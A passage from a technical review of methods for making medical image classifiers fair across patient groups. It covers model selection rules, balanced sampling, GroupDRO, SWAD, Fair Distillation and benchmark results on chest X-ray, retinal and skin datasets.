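$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{g \in G}\left(\mathrm{AUC}^{\text{best}}_g - \mathrm{AUC}_g\right)^2}.$$

For candidate 2, this is the square root of 0.03² + 0.01², or 0.032, the smallest of the four. Candidate 2's AUC is 0.01 lower than candidate 3's in group B but 0.05 higher in group A. That looks like a good trade, especially since a difference of 0.01 is often due to chance.

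### How much the rule matters

Zong and colleagues applied the three rules to models from standard training, for 18 combinations of dataset and attribute. They ranked the rules from 1 (best) to 3 in each combination and averaged the ranks:

| Rule | Worst-group AUC | AUC gap | Pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best pooled AUC | 2.53 | 2.29 | 1.56 |
| Closest to ideal point | 1.93 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| Minimax Pareto | 1.49 | 1.65 | 2.29 |

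The Pareto rule was significantly better than the pooled rule on worst-group AUC and not significantly worse on pooled AUC, though the second result was close. With three rules and 18 combinations, average ranks must differ by about 0.78 for the test to show a significant difference. They differed by 1.04 for worst-group AUC and 0.73 for pooled AUC.

Ranks also don't show how large an effect is. Based on the published AUCs, switching from the pooled rule to the Pareto rule raised worst-group AUC by a median of about 0.005 and lowered pooled AUC by a median of about 0.006. Two rows of the table contain inconsistent figures, but leaving them out barely changes either median. On the two chest X-ray datasets, worst-group AUC rose by between 0.001 and 0.006. Every change larger than 0.02, in either direction, came from a dataset with 550 images or fewer.

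In such small datasets, the choice of model can depend on chance. On PAPILA, the retinal dataset with 420 images, the Pareto rule lowered worst-group AUC across age groups from 0.559 to 0.532. The validation set had about 42 images. About 18 came from people under 60, and only one or two of those showed glaucoma. The minimum number of diseased and healthy images per group should therefore apply to the validation set as well as the test set. The chosen model's validation AUC will also tend to be too high, because the developer selected the model for its high validation AUC.

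Still, the Pareto rule takes almost no extra computation, since the candidates already exist. The choice of selection rule also affects comparisons between training methods. If researchers choose a new method's model by worst-group AUC and the standard model by pooled AUC, they attribute the effect of the selection rule to the new method. Of 17 fairness papers that Zong and colleagues reviewed, five did not state how the final models were chosen.

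### Balanced sampling

Standard training minimises the average loss over all images, where the loss is a measure of how wrong the model's scores are. If group $g$ has $n_g$ of the $N$ training images and an average loss of $L_g$, its share of the total weight is $n_g/N$. Balanced sampling gives every group the same weight:

$$\text{standard: } \sum_{g \in G} \frac{n_g}{N}\,L_g \qquad\qquad \text{balanced: } \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} L_g$$

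The developer trains the model in batches, small sets of images that are each used for one update of the weights. To fill a balanced batch, the developer picks a group at random with equal probability, draws an image from it, and repeats until the batch is full. If there are two groups and the smaller one supplies 10% of the images, each of its images appears nine times as often as an image from the larger group.

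Repeating images adds no new patients, so the model may memorise the existing ones. This risk is greatest for very small groups. Patients under 20 account for 0.8% of the images in CheXpert, so with five equally weighted age bands, each of their images would appear 25 times as often as in standard training.

In MEDFAIR, balancing by sex or race slightly lowered worst-group AUC on both chest X-ray datasets, by 0.002 to 0.006. The reported drop from balancing by age on MIMIC-CXR is much larger, from 0.811 to 0.710, but less reliable than the results for sex and race. AUC for the best-served age group also fell, from 0.864 to 0.780, while pooled AUC hardly changed, which suggests that Zong and colleagues scored the two models on different age bands.

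### GroupDRO

GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, changes the weights of the groups as training goes on. It works like this:

1. Give every group the same weight $q_g$.
2. Calculate the average loss $L_g$ of each group in the current batch.
3. Multiply each group's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, so that groups with a higher loss gain weight, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
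4. Update the model to reduce the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$, then return to step 2 with a new batch.

The weight update in step 3 is

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{h \in G} q_h\, e^{\eta L_h}},$$

where $\eta$ controls how fast the weights change. Suppose two groups have losses of 0.3 and 0.7, and $\eta$ is 0.5. After one update, the weight of the second group rises from 0.50 to 0.55. If the losses stayed the same, it would reach 0.88 after ten updates. In practice the group's loss should fall as its weight rises, and the weights settle. If $\eta$ is zero, the weights never change and the method amounts to balanced sampling.

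The group with the highest loss isn't always the one with the lowest AUC, because loss depends on prevalence. A model that gives every patient their group's prevalence as the predicted risk has a loss of 0.69 in a group where half the patients are ill and 0.20 in one where 5% are, although its AUC is 0.5 in both. GroupDRO could therefore give a group more weight simply because the disease is common in it.

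Wrong labels also keep a group's loss high. In their 2022 study of chest X-ray classifiers, Zhang and colleagues had a radiologist read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that a program had labelled "no finding". Only 64.1% of these labels were right. Label accuracy was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40, with no significant difference by sex or ethnicity. The classifiers also did worse on older patients. GroupDRO could therefore give the most weight to the patients with the least reliable labels.

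### Nine methods on chest X-rays

Zhang and colleagues compared standard training with nine alternatives on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Two of these were balanced sampling and training a separate model for each group. Three were designed to help the worst-served patients: GroupDRO, Just Train Twice and ARL. Just Train Twice trains a second model with extra weight on the images the first got wrong, while ARL uses a second network to find images to give more weight. The other four alternatives were designed to equalise error rates across groups.

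The researchers trained DenseNet-121 networks to detect a collapsed lung, a fracture or the absence of any finding. They grouped patients by race, sex and four age bands. They chose the settings for every method by worst-group AUC on validation images, which makes the comparison between methods fairer than most.

None of the other methods significantly beat balanced sampling for the worst group on any measure, including AUC. Just Train Twice and ARL tended to do worse and to give less accurate probabilities. Balanced sampling beat standard training in some cases, mainly on AUC. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow because they treat every X-ray as independent, although many patients had several. Narrow intervals make significant differences easier to find, so they don't explain why no method showed a significant advantage over balanced sampling.

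Three of the equalising methods add a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, to the loss when scores differ between groups. Zhang and colleagues raised $\lambda$ step by step and found that no value improved overall performance for any group, because every gain in sensitivity came with a loss of specificity. High values equalised the error rates, but AUC fell a lot and the probabilities became less accurate for every group, a form of levelling down that is hard to justify in diagnosis.

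### Why "not significant" may undersell one method

MEDFAIR covers more kinds of image. Zong and colleagues compared standard training with ten other methods, using the Pareto rule to choose every model. Their average ranks for worst-group AUC over the same 18 combinations, where 1 is best and 11 is worst, include:

| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| SWAD | 2.79 |
| LAFTR | 4.55 |
| Standard training | 5.12 |
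| GroupDRO | 5.69 |
| Balanced sampling | 6.13 |
| SAM | 7.83 |

LAFTR is an adversarial method that trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the classifier's internal features, and trains the classifier to make that prediction fail.

No method was significantly better than standard training on worst-group AUC, the AUC gap or pooled AUC. But with 11 methods, average ranks have to differ by about 3.6 to be significant, so this test can easily miss a modest benefit. SWAD, which averages the model's weights over many points in training, had a higher worst-group AUC than standard training in 14 of the 18 combinations. Three of the four exceptions came from datasets with 550 images or fewer, and the fourth came from a test set with about 35 diseased patients. SWAD's gains by sex and race on the chest X-ray datasets were small but consistent, at 0.006 to 0.009.

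SWAD doesn't use group labels. Zong and colleagues suggest it does well because it makes a model more robust in general, while many other methods each address only one cause of bias and real datasets have several.

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) found similar results in a newer benchmark, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, which compared a dozen methods on seven image datasets. Most fairness methods did not significantly beat carefully tuned standard training. The exception was data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), which often narrowed the gaps between groups without lowering accuracy. The learning rate, optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights) and pretrained starting weights also made a clear difference, while network depth mattered less.

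Only two of the seven datasets, HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick17k, are medical, and Tan and colleagues compared accuracy rather than AUC. Their results are still a good reason to tune the standard model properly before trying anything more complicated.

### Fair Distillation

Masroor and colleagues claim a much larger improvement for Fair Distillation. They first train a shared network with a loss that gives more weight to difficult images and to groups whose losses differ from the rest. They also use CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. They then freeze this network and train a new final layer, called a "teacher", for each group. Finally, they train a single "student" layer for everyone, mostly to imitate the teacher for each patient's group.

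Across 11 combinations of dataset and attribute from five datasets, the method's average worst-group AUC was 0.905, compared with 0.882 for the weighted loss alone, 0.835 for SWAD, 0.813 for GroupDRO and 0.808 for standard training. Its advantage over all four was statistically significant.

Balanced sampling was not among the baselines, so these results don't contradict Zhang and colleagues. Masroor and colleagues also split every attribute into two groups, which can hide a weak one. For two datasets, they show how worst-group AUC by sex changed as they added each part of the method:

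| Training | HAM10000 | PAPILA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.883 | 0.827 |
| Standard with CutMix | 0.879 | 0.821 |
| Weighted loss | 0.915 | 0.891 |
| Weighted loss with CutMix | 0.928 | 0.919 |
| Fair Distillation | 0.955 | 0.951 |

About 60% of the gain on HAM10000 and 75% of the gain on PAPILA came before distillation, so a developer might get most of the benefit from the weighted loss and CutMix alone, in about half the training time.

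The PAPILA figures are also very uncertain. A fifth of the dataset would include about seven images of men with glaucoma, so an AUC of 0.83 would have a standard error of about 0.10. HAM10000 is larger, but Zong and colleagues list its number of patients as unknown, so images of the same person could be in both the training and test sets. An independent test that split the data by patient and used balanced sampling as a baseline would be much more convincing.

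### Penalties on error rates and rankings

In *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026) try to reduce differences in error rates between groups rather than raise low AUCs. In each batch, their method searches all age, race and sex groups together for the group whose diseased images have the lowest average score and the group whose healthy images have the highest. It then adds a penalty if the first group's lowest-scoring diseased images don't score above the batch's healthy images, and a matching penalty for the second group's highest-scoring healthy images.

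They measure disparity by comparing the lowest and highest rates in any group:

$$\text{disparity} = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{lowest sensitivity}}{\text{highest sensitivity}} + \frac{\text{lowest FPR}}{\text{highest FPR}}\right).$$

If sensitivity is 60% in one group and 80% in another, and the FPR is 10% and 20%, the disparity is 1 − (0.75 + 0.5)/2 = 0.375. These are the averages over age, race and sex:

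| Dataset | Standard training | GroupDRO | New penalty | Change in pooled AUC from the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, 3,300 people | 0.354 | 0.323 | 0.226 | −0.006 |
| MIMIC-CXR, 82,282 images | 0.254 | 0.163 | 0.127 | −0.007 |

The drop in disparity is substantial, and the small change in pooled AUC suggests that the method did not simply make the model worse for everyone. But Kurian and colleagues report neither worst-group AUC nor each group's sensitivity, so readers can't tell whether the worst-served patients gained. A ratio also exaggerates small differences, since FPRs of 1% and 2% give the same ratio as 20% and 40%. The researchers compared their method with five other fairness methods, but not with plain balanced sampling. They also did not test separate thresholds for each group, which could reduce such disparities without retraining.

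Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving model fairness in image-based computer-aided diagnosis*, used a loss closer to AUC. It penalises pairs in which a healthy image scores higher than a diseased one, and they updated the model on one group per batch. To measure fairness, they scored each group by comparing its diseased images with all healthy images in the dataset, then took the gap between the highest and lowest group scores. On four large datasets of chest X-rays and eye images, the gap shrank in 15 of 17 comparisons, by more than 35% in 12 of them.

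Pooled AUC mostly changed by no more than 1%, but it fell by 1% to 2.5% on Covid-19 X-rays. Lin and colleagues also report better results than with oversampling, which the other two studies didn't include as a baseline. Their main measure is a gap between groups, so the result is encouraging for equality but doesn't establish that worst-group AUC rose.

### Whether the image reveals the group

What a method can do also depends on whether a network can tell the groups apart. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, measured this by training networks to predict a patient's group from the image. Their results include:

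| Dataset | Attribute | AUC for predicting the group |
|---|---|---|
| PAPILA (retinal photographs) | Sex | 0.642 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | Sex | 0.723 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | Age | 0.803 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin photographs) | Skin type | 0.891 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Race | 0.936 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | Sex | 0.986 |

Whether a network can recognise a patient's group affects who is harmed when one group's labels are wrong. Suppose two groups are the same size, and in each, 80% of patients whose images look a certain way have a disease. In the first group, doctors recorded a quarter of those sick patients as healthy, so the labels show 60% instead of 80%. A network that can recognise the group will learn 60% for the first group and 80% for the second, while one that can't will learn 70% for both, which spreads the error over everyone.

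Jones and colleagues tested this by relabelling a random 25% of the diseased patients in one group as healthy. In the datasets where groups were hard to tell apart (an AUC below 0.9), accuracy didn't fall significantly for either group. Where they were easy to tell apart, accuracy fell mainly in the mislabelled group. So when a network can't distinguish the groups, biased labels may slightly reduce accuracy for all patients, and comparing the groups wouldn't reveal it.

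The experiments covered only standard training, but the results suggest limits for other methods. An adversarial method has little to remove if the image contains only faint signs of the patient's group, and if the signs are clear, removing them may also remove signs of disease.

Fair Distillation has a related problem because its student model is not given the patient's group, so it can match the right teacher only if it can infer the group from the image. Sex is hardest to recognise in HAM10000 and PAPILA, so the extra 0.03 from distillation on those two datasets is unlikely to come from learning separate rules for men and women. The additional training or chance could explain it just as well.

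### From one hospital to another

Hospitals often use models trained on another hospital's patients. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on five other chest X-ray datasets from the US, Spain and Vietnam. They measured fairness as the difference between two groups in the rate of missed disease.

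On MIMIC-CXR itself, the rate of missed enlarged hearts under standard training differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Several methods, including GroupDRO and an adversarial method called DANN, could close this gap while keeping a similar AUC. This does not necessarily conflict with Zhang and colleagues' results, because a shift in one group's scores can close a gap in missed disease without improving the ranking of patients. However, among models for "no finding", those with more equal error rates had larger differences in calibration between groups.

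A model's fairness at one hospital often did not carry over to others. Yang and colleagues compared models within each of 16 combinations of finding and attribute. In every combination, models with a higher AUC on MIMIC-CXR also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere. The correlation between fairness on MIMIC-CXR and fairness elsewhere ranged from 0.98 (fluid around the lungs, by age) to −0.50 (collapsed lung, by sex and race combined). It was only weakly positive in three combinations and negative in five, where choosing the fairest model on MIMIC-CXR would tend to give a less fair one elsewhere.

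A change of hospital can affect groups differently. A model trained on CheXpert misclassified sick men and women as healthy at almost the same rate. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men, which opened a gap of about 3 points. Models that rely on a coincidence in their training data are especially vulnerable to such changes. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), the AUC of standard models fell by 0.10 to 0.25 on test data that lacked a misleading pattern from the training data.

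Yang and colleagues then asked how a developer should choose a model without data from the new hospital. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, finding and attribute, choosing the model whose internal features contained the least information about the patient's group led to smaller gaps than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Among training methods, DANN did best. They report P values as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, which a rank test on 42 results per method could not produce. They seem to have treated 1,000 random resamples as new data, so the direction of the result is more credible than its reported significance.

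These gaps in error rates don't show what happens to worst-group AUC. MEDFAIR provides some evidence on that, because Zong and colleagues also tested their models on a second dataset, in eight combinations. LAFTR, the adversarial method, had ranked slightly ahead of standard training on worst-group AUC on the original dataset, but on the second its average rank was 6.4, compared with 3.9 for standard training. Removing signs of a patient's group may therefore make error rates more equal at a new hospital without helping the model rank patients in the group where its AUC is lowest. SWAD again came first, with an average rank of 1.75, and its worst-group AUC was 0.002 to 0.014 higher than that of standard training in all six chest X-ray combinations.
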